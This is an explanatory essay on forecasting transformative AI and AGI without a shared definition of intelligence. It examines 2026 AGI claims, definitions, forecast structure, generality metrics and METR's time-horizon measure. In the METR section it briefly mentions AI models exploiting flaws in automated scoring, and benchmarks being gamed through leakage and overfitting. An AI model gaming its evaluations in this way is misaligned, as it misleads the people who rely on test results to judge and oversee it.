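# Forecasting transformative AI without an agreed definition of intelligence

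## What a forecast of transformative AI has to specify

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition leaves open how the systems work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is a system at or above human level across most or all cognitive tasks. A set of specialized programs could transform an economy without any one of them being general, and a general system could change little for years because of cost or law. Researchers and companies publish forecasts of both, although they share no definition of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that a survey from about two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions. Whether forecasters need to choose among them depends on what a forecast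 contains.

### The claims of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer software. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." Huang was hardly a neutral judge: The Next Web, in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang had also announced the achievement of AGI once before, in March, as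 Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

Neither man named a test, and Huang gave no definition. Brockman could have used OpenAI's definition, but before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he described AGI as "this blurry thing." OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize. Brockman now said that the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Someone who had predicted AGI for September 2026 could not have told from these remarks whether the prediction had come true.

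A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a scholarly association with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Others include a "coffee test," which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home, and a test in which an agent has to adapt to unfamiliar computer-generated environments. The paper also covered many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with scoring rules that let anyone compare different systems on the same material. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

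The comparison was inconclusive, partly because of gaps in the evidence. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and the Society had to use results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but the Society could not credit Astra with finding it. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof, and that the company had then used Astra to formalize and check it.

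More testing could fill those gaps, but it could not produce a generally accepted test for AGI, which the Society also found missing. Without one, readers of even a complete table of results would have to choose which rows count. Aguilera Briones showed how much that choice matters by taking the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checking it against several families of definitions. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on human psychological testing, efficiency in learning new skills, or graded levels of ability. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on how far AI had replaced labor. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date. But they differ because the definitions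 concern different quantities, and newer evidence would not change that.

### Definition, theory and measure

Arguments about AGI conflate three things that a forecaster has reason to separate. A definition determines what a word refers to. A theory explains why a system that can do one thing can also do another. A measure is a procedure that produces a number.

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Informed readers have disagreed about whether the same model meets this definition. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed a claim by the writer Dean Ball that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did. The wording allows such disagreement because "most" work could mean most hours, wages or occupations. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information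 Age that "economically valuable work" also contains a value judgment; caring for one's own children, for instance, earns no wage.

An older definition, from 1997, poses a different problem because a system might meet its first condition without meeting its last, or the reverse. The definition, as quoted by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, requires AGI to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. An observer could check the last condition by watching factories and armies, but the first concerns the machine's inner workings.

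In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that predicting the next word of a text requires considerable knowledge of the world, so a model that masters language gains an open-ended range of other abilities. On this view, AGI arrived with the early language models, which were general but not yet very good. The argument is about more than the definition of AGI, because it implies that skill in one area will bring skill in others, and evidence could count against that. The link does not hold in people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that linguistic and reasoning abilities are not so cleanly separated in language models.

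Measures can exist without either of the other two. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too ill-defined to answer and replaced it with a test. Levels can also exist without a measure. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", but, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* observed, they did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must manage before it counts as general.

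*A Definition of AGI* (2025), a prominent proposal, has all three components. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human cognition, which provides ten broad domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. Its measure adapts human psychological tests to each domain and combines the results into an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%. A reader can accept these scores as a fair summary of the tests and still doubt that a model of human cognition describes machines, or that an educated adult is the right standard.

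The doubt about human tests concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. When a person passes the bar exam, an employer assumes they have other abilities that the exam didn't test, such as remembering last week's meeting with a client, because in people these abilities usually come together. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine with the same score may not be able to do what a person with that score could do. The results in *A Definition of AGI* support this for the models of 2025, which were strong in areas that draw on knowledge but had critical deficits in storing long-term memories.

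Even a test designed for machines can have limited construct validity. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and Astra came close to a perfect score in one of two test configurations. But in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI because the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The foundation had expressed the same reservation when it launched the benchmark, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's score.

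### The four parts of a forecast

None of this yet shows that a forecaster needs a definition of intelligence. That depends on where in the forecast the word would have to appear. A forecast that starts from present evidence about AI has four parts, though published forecasts often leave some of them unstated:

- The event is what the forecaster expects to happen.
- The resolution rule is the written condition that decides whether it has happened.
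- The quantity measured now is the present evidence, such as a benchmark score or the share of some kind of work that AI already does.
- The bridging assumption links that quantity to the event.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry's claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have written a rule for judging whether an AI system has general ability. They listed ten substantially different tasks and agreed to treat success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Such a rule lets people with incompatible views of intelligence agree on what a system has done, though they may still disagree about whether eight out of ten should count as AGI.

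A smaller, invented forecast illustrates all four parts. Suppose the predicted event is that, by the end of 2030, AI will do most of the tax preparation that Americans now pay other people to do. For a resolution rule, the forecaster might say that the annual number of returns signed by a paid human preparer must fall below half its 2025 level by 2030. This rule is clear, but it can give the wrong answer. If software does all the work and a human still signs, the forecast resolves "no" even though the event has occurred. If Congress simplifies the tax code and people start filing for themselves, it resolves "yes" even though AI had little to do with the change. A survey of how preparers spend their hours would catch both errors, at some expense, without requiring a view about intelligence.

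A forecaster also has to specify a quantity to measure now. OpenAI says that Astra can draft a tax return from a W-2, the form on which American employers report wages, but a forecaster would want to know how often it succeeds. For example, a tester might give a model the papers for 500 past returns and find that it completes 90% of them without a mistake that an experienced preparer would have to fix.

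The bridging assumption then has to carry the forecaster from those 500 returns to the market in 2030. It contains several claims. The sample has to resemble the work of real clients, who lose receipts and forget about second jobs. Performance has to improve enough, at a low enough price, to make the software a substitute for a preparer. And clients, firms and the tax authority have to let the software do the job. If the forecaster gives the claim about the sample a probability of 0.9, the claim about improvement 0.8 if the sample is sound, and adoption 0.5 if both of those hold, then the chance that the whole chain holds is

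0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

With these made-up numbers, adoption is the weakest part of the forecast. A study of how tax firms buy software might improve that part a good deal, while a better account of intelligence would help little.

### Where a theory might be necessary

The tax forecast is an easy case because the test and the prediction involve the same kind of work. Transformative AI would involve thousands of kinds of work, including some that do not exist yet, and no tester can sample them all. The question is then whether the event, the measure or the bridging assumption needs a theory of general intelligence. Such a theory would explain what makes a system able to do many different things, and could be used to predict the system's performance on tasks that nobody has tried.

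A forecast of transformative AI can specify its event without defining intelligence. A forecaster can describe an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution in terms of output, employment or health. The resolution rule still has to state which statistic counts and how far it must move, which is a hard problem of economic measurement. A forecast of AGI is more vulnerable to disagreement over what intelligence means, because the word is part of the event being forecast. Laws that use the term have the same problem. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible." Forecasters also can't treat an announcement of AGI as a sign of transformation. Three days after Huang's post, Roytburg (2026) explained in Fortune why investors did not care, in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

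Whether the measure needs a theory depends on its design. A task-based measure, which records which specified tasks a system completes, how well and how reliably, requires only a list of tasks and a way to grade them. The AGI Score takes its list of domains from a theory of human cognition, so anyone who rejects the theory has less reason to trust the total.

The harder dispute is over the bridging assumption. A model that can complete nine out of ten tax returns may not be useful for scheduling hospital nurses. To judge whether it is, a forecaster needs either direct evidence about scheduling or a reason to think that models that succeed at tax returns also tend to succeed at scheduling.

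There are three positions on what can count as such a reason. The first is to forecast without a theory of intelligence, by measuring AI on the work that matters and following how the results and their economic consequences change. The second is that a forecast has to start from a theory of intelligence, because results on known tasks give no secure basis for predictions about unfamiliar ones until researchers can explain what produces general ability. The third, between these two, is to infer a general ability statistically from the way scores on many tests rise and fall together, and to use it to predict further results without claiming to know what that ability is.

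## The case for forecasting by tasks and effects

Forecasters can do without a theory of intelligence if they predict what AI will do and what effects that will have. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts that in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote about computers that could substitute for any human function in an organization, and discussed them in purely economic terms. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another leading AI researcher, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test," which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his suggestion that researchers could then measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

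Nilsson's lecture slides list sample occupations, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. A hotel manager can check whether a machine has cleaned a room without having a view on how it thinks. But machines can change an occupation without passing the test. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so measurements of human-level abilities may be irrelevant to whether AI replaces workers. An online booking system can reduce a hotel's need for receptionists even though it couldn't do a receptionist's job.

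### Defining the event by its effects

Holden Karnofsky, then of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effects in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The short version, a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

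- AI can do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the most significant driver of such a transition.
- AI can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centered on AI becomes the most significant driver of such a transition.

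A system that generates hypotheses and designs experiments might qualify as transformative even if it lacks many human abilities. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. An important part of his reasoning was that there were many possible paths to it, some of which would not require AI to replicate most functions of the brain.

The detailed definition is only partly about effects. Its condition about jobs concerns what AI can do at a given cost, and AI could meet it before employers reorganize any work. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too. Much of that assumption is about adoption.

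Five years later Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, focused on the scientific route and named it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system or a collection in which some AIs write papers, others check them for errors, and "manager" AIs divide up the work. Karnofsky wanted to drop some "unnecessary baggage" from the AGI debate, since something narrower could be enough to transform the world. The number of human minds now limits the supply of new ideas. Karnofsky expects a feedback loop in which PASTA systems could find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would then produce more ideas.

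A tester could check for PASTA by listing what researchers do and trying AI on each activity. However, the definition doesn't specify how much research would speed up. Computers have already taken over calculations and simulations that scientists once did by hand, and the remaining activities might follow gradually while discoveries continue at a familiar pace. Explosive progress is therefore a separate prediction that needs evidence about what holds research back.

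### Transformation without faster growth

Economic growth seems to offer a clearer way to judge whether a forecast came true. In her 2020 forecast from biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. She estimated the computation AI needs by comparison with brains and evolution.

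This rule could miss the event. Suppose growth slows to 1% a year while AI gradually takes over most work and most government decisions. After 150 years, the economy would be about 4.4 times its original size. That growth would look unremarkable, even if people had lost control of their institutions. Growth is also an imperfect guide to the past, since the world economy grew much faster in the decades after 1940 than during the Industrial Revolution.

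The objection is a good reason not to use growth as the only resolution rule, but it doesn't apply to every definition by effects. Karnofsky's condition about surveillance and weapons, for example, has no growth threshold. Most readers took the definition to mean something much smaller than Open Philanthropy intended, like the "4th industrial revolution" of popular discussion, so it later illustrated the scale of change with six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) notes the same problem in policy debates, where some people use the term for changes on the scale of electricity and others for far more drastic ones.

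Forecasters can reduce the ambiguity by giving separate probabilities for several effects, each with its own resolution rule. One effect might be a tenfold rise in growth, and another a fall in labor's share of income to below 20%. People would still disagree about which effects count as "transformative," but a theory of intelligence would not settle that.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

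A forecaster also needs a measure of present AI. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They argue that intelligence has no stable definition and that its benchmarks are poor guides to practical performance. They find three assumptions behind using intelligence as the measure, and give each a formula. In the formulas, f(t) is a model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the probability distribution of how likely each task is to come up.

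- **Generality** is the assumption that a system should do well across a broad range of tasks. Its measure is the average score, E[f(t)], for tasks drawn from Q.
- **Stability** is the assumption that a fixed list of tasks can represent what matters. Its measure is F(f(t₁), …, f(tₙ)), where F is a predetermined rule for combining the scores on that list.
- **Realism** is the assumption that a real property, intelligence, produces the scores. A set of numbers I describes the property, and a function g converts it into a score on each task. The measure is E[g(t, I)], again for tasks drawn from Q.

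Dhar and colleagues claim that evaluation needs only generality. They first try to show that evaluation does not depend on stability or realism, using a thought experiment in which three engineers each design a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer optimizes average performance across the sports and gets a robot that can play them all. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third assumes that a single "athletic intelligence" underlies all performance. Dhar and colleagues say that this approach fails because the sports make incompatible demands, which no finite set of numbers can capture.

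The thought experiment proves less than Dhar and colleagues suggest. The robot unsurprisingly fails at polo, which its engineer left out. And three numbers are enough to describe performance in three sports, if I is the list of scores and g picks out the relevant one. Realism in this weak form is trivially true. It becomes a substantial claim only if a few numbers can predict scores on many tasks, including tasks nobody has tried. But Dhar and colleagues are right that a tester can estimate an average over Q without knowing what produces the scores.

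Random sampling makes such an average informative about tasks outside the test. If a tester draws n tasks independently from Q, the error in the estimated average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a model's scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/√9 = 0.1 with nine tasks and 0.3/√900 = 0.01 with 900. Pollsters use the same principle to estimate the views of people they never called, without needing a theory of how people form opinions. Dhar and colleagues overstate the benefit in one respect. In their final formula, extra questions on each task reduce the error as fast as extra tasks do, but a thousand more questions about tax returns would not show how well a model schedules nurses.

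This is probably the best argument for forecasting without a theory, but it covers only the population of tasks from which the tester sampled. Karnofsky's condition about jobs fits the argument well, because the work people did in 2016 is a fixed population that testers could in principle sample. PASTA fits it less well, because nobody has yet identified some of the research such systems would have to do.

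### Choosing the tasks and the difficulty scale

Someone still has to choose Q. Suppose model A succeeds at 90% of office tasks and 10% of physical tasks, while model B succeeds at 60% and 50%. If office tasks get 80% of the weight, A averages 74% and B 58%. If they get 40%, A averages 42% and B 54%. Neither weighting is correct in general, but the event being forecast can determine which one to use. For Karnofsky's condition about wages, each task's weight is its share of world wages in 2016, a figure economists could dispute without discussing intelligence.

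Averages also hide differences between models, and Dhar and colleagues use this fact to argue that generality is necessary. One model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest, yet both may have the same average. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and plot a curve ψ(h) that gives a model's average score at each level. The spread S of the curve measures how widely the model's successes scatter around their mean difficulty, h̄:

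S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

They now define generality as 1/S. Their original formula was an average over Q, the kind of measure they have just rejected.

The new formula has the strange consequence that a more capable model can score as less general. Suppose a model solves every task up to difficulty k and nothing harder. Its successes have a mean difficulty of k/2, and the integral gives S² = k³/12. A weak model with k = 2 has a spread of about 0.82 and a generality of about 1.22. A stronger model with k = 8 can do everything the weak one can and much more, but its spread is about 6.53 and its generality is about 0.15, one eighth of the weak model's.

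Dhar and colleagues attribute their approach to *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), but that paper uses a different formula. It defines the spread as √(2M − Ψ²), where Ψ is the area under the curve and M is the integral of h × ψ(h). For a model with a clean cutoff at k, Ψ = k and M = k²/2, so the spread is zero for any k. Both models in the example are therefore fully general, but Ψ, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call capability, is 2 for the weak model and 8 for the strong one. The 2021 paper explicitly allows for a general assistant that can do only simple things. Such an assistant might not change an economy much, so a forecaster who reported generality without capability would leave out the more important number.

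Both formulas depend on the difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied theirs to 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. On one scale, a flower was difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and the most general program was a type of decision tree. On another, difficulty was the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, and the most general program was a support vector machine. Changing the scale also changed which program was most capable. For economic forecasts, a natural scale is the time a skilled person needs for a task, as in time-horizon estimates, but that scale is also a choice.

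### Are people general?

Many definitions of AGI treat people as the standard of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this is a mistake, because evolution specialized people for survival in the physical world. People seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers can run programs that play far better, so he is good only by human standards and humans in general are bad at chess.

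Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

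The reply is sound, but most possible problems never arise in the economy. Today's paid work consists mainly of tasks that people can do, so a system with only the human range of abilities could still transform the economy. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, human parity is not a natural boundary between narrow and general systems. Forecasters then have even more reason to name the tasks that matter, including useful ones that people can't do.

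Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialists will outperform generalists, arguing that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, while real tasks often share structure, and they accept that training on several related tasks can improve performance. Their main example of a successful specialist, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, dates from 2021, so it can't show how today's general-purpose models compare with specialists.

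Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new goal for the field, "superhuman adaptable intelligence," which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills, because they think testing an ever-growing list of skills one by one would never end. But a tester would still have to decide which new skills to include, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility."

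### Dropping AGI as a goal

Other critics want researchers to stop organizing their field around AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. People who use the same word assume they share a goal. Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment can refute. Value judgments pass for technical ones, and incentives or luck favor goals with little merit. Researchers appeal to "generality" and put off deciding what a system is for. And many communities and academic disciplines have no part in choosing the goals.

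The complaint about generality also applies to Dhar and colleagues. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and performance on unseen tasks. The two formulas in *On the Measure of a Model* show how easily a writer can move from one notion to another.

Under an agreement reported in late 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That is a fairly clear resolution rule, but the profits could come from a narrow product, and a very capable system might earn less because of competition. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that such definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build AGI, and that the term's vagueness helps executives attract private and public money while avoiding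 accountability.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that better definitions could rescue AGI as a goal. They still recommend many specific goals instead, partly because they think the words "intelligence" and "general" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

These arguments concern what researchers should aim for. They do not show that AGI is impossible or that nobody should forecast it, and a government may need such a forecast simply because companies are spending heavily trying to build AGI. But the demand for specific goals supports forecasting by tasks, since a specific goal is almost a resolution rule. The point about hidden values also applies to task-based forecasts, since weighting tasks by wages leaves out unpaid work.

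### Thermometers before a theory of heat

The history of thermometers suggests that measurement without a theory need not be arbitrary, even though it involves all these choices. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how early investigators wanted to infer temperature from the expansion of a liquid such as mercury. They had to know whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but to find out, they seemed to need a thermometer they already trusted.

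Investigators escaped this circle gradually. Crude instruments agreed with the sense of touch well enough for people to place some trust in them, and then to use them to correct touch, for example when lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. Investigators looked for fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, and found that even these varied with conditions. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air at different densities. This gave him a reason to prefer air without relying on a theory of heat. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed a definition of temperature based on thermodynamics in the 1840s and 1850s, when people had been using thermometers for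 about two centuries.

AI researchers can make similar checks. If two random samples of accounting tasks rank the same models in very different orders, at least one sample is a poor test, however intelligence is defined. Researchers can discard or enlarge such tests, then compare scores on the tests they keep with results from accounting firms.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Bodies left in contact reach the same temperature, which was evidence that thermometers were tracking a single quantity. Nothing comparable guarantees that accounting and nursing draw on a single ability. AI systems, unlike water, can also be adapted to the tests that measure them, and developers compete for high scores on popular benchmarks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that test questions can leak into training data and that developers can fit their models too closely to a benchmark. Several tests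 could then agree because developers had optimized for all of them.

The most serious difficulty for forecasters is measuring beyond the range they can test. In the 1780s the English potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. The method was useful in pottery, but Wedgwood also converted his clay scale to degrees Fahrenheit by assuming that a relationship found at lower temperatures held at higher ones. His conversion put the melting point of cast iron at almost 18,000°F, when it is roughly 2,200°F. Other investigators, who also lacked a settled theory of heat, exposed the error by comparing several new instruments at high temperatures. They had furnaces hot enough for the comparison, but forecasters of transformative AI have no transformed economy in which to check their measures.

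## Task length as a measure of capability

The most developed task-based measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a four-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model itself may need much less time, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running list of results.

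A long series of short tasks doesn't count as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### How METR measures it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, choosing which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30.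 The procedure has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable human time, an expert estimates one.
2. The AI attempts each task several times, with the same instructions and with tools such as a command line. Software scores the results, and METR's staff look for runs in which the AI exploited a flaw in the scoring.
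3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance is about 23%.

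The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. For 80%, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 48 minutes long. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

At 99%, the formula gives this model a horizon of about 70 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because the data can't support them. One of the paper's main authors later estimated, in a METR post on the method's limits, that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. An employer who needs near-perfect work therefore learns little from a four-hour horizon.

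Even the 50% figure averages over very different results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently affected which of these tasks it could do.

### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

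In January 2026 METR replaced its original set of tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the update added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and kept the old estimates for the earliest models. The long-run trend hardly changed, with time horizons doubling every 196 days. But for models since 2023, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

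METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on the open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

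| Estimate | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, models from 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, long-run trend | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 129 days (104 to 158) | 7 times (5 to 11) |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January and November figures show that progress has been faster than the long-run trend, but not that it sped up again during 2026, because the November figure is equivalent to about 110 days, which lies inside the January interval. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizable share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. The November result shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

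Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The intervals overlap too much to tell from these estimates alone how much better the newer model was.

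Cotra, who now works at METR, had used the trend to make a forecast in January 2026. The long-run doubling time implied a best horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median guess to 24 hours in case progress was speeding up, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March she considered the forecast much too conservative. A work week is about 40 hours, so the November result was near the top of her range, although METR obtained it with a different set of tasks.

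### Few long tasks, mostly in software

METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are unreliable. That set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human times for five of them and estimates for the other 26.

Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of them can change a result substantially. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR recalculated the horizons without the tasks whose text is public, in case models had seen them in training. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at problems of that type.

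METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, and its confidence intervals are meant to reflect this. It calculates them by repeatedly drawing new samples from its existing tasks. This shows how much the result depends on particular software tasks, but not how it would change if the set included other kinds of work.

METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a four-hour software horizon would have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes for such work. METR estimated a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 making coffee in the real world. In response to the charge of software bias, METR accepts that horizon length varies by orders of magnitude between fields, but points out that it found similar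 exponential growth in several of them.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness," such as an environment that changes while the AI is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. Kwa and colleagues again emphasized the trend, since performance was improving at a similar rate on the messy and the tidy tasks.

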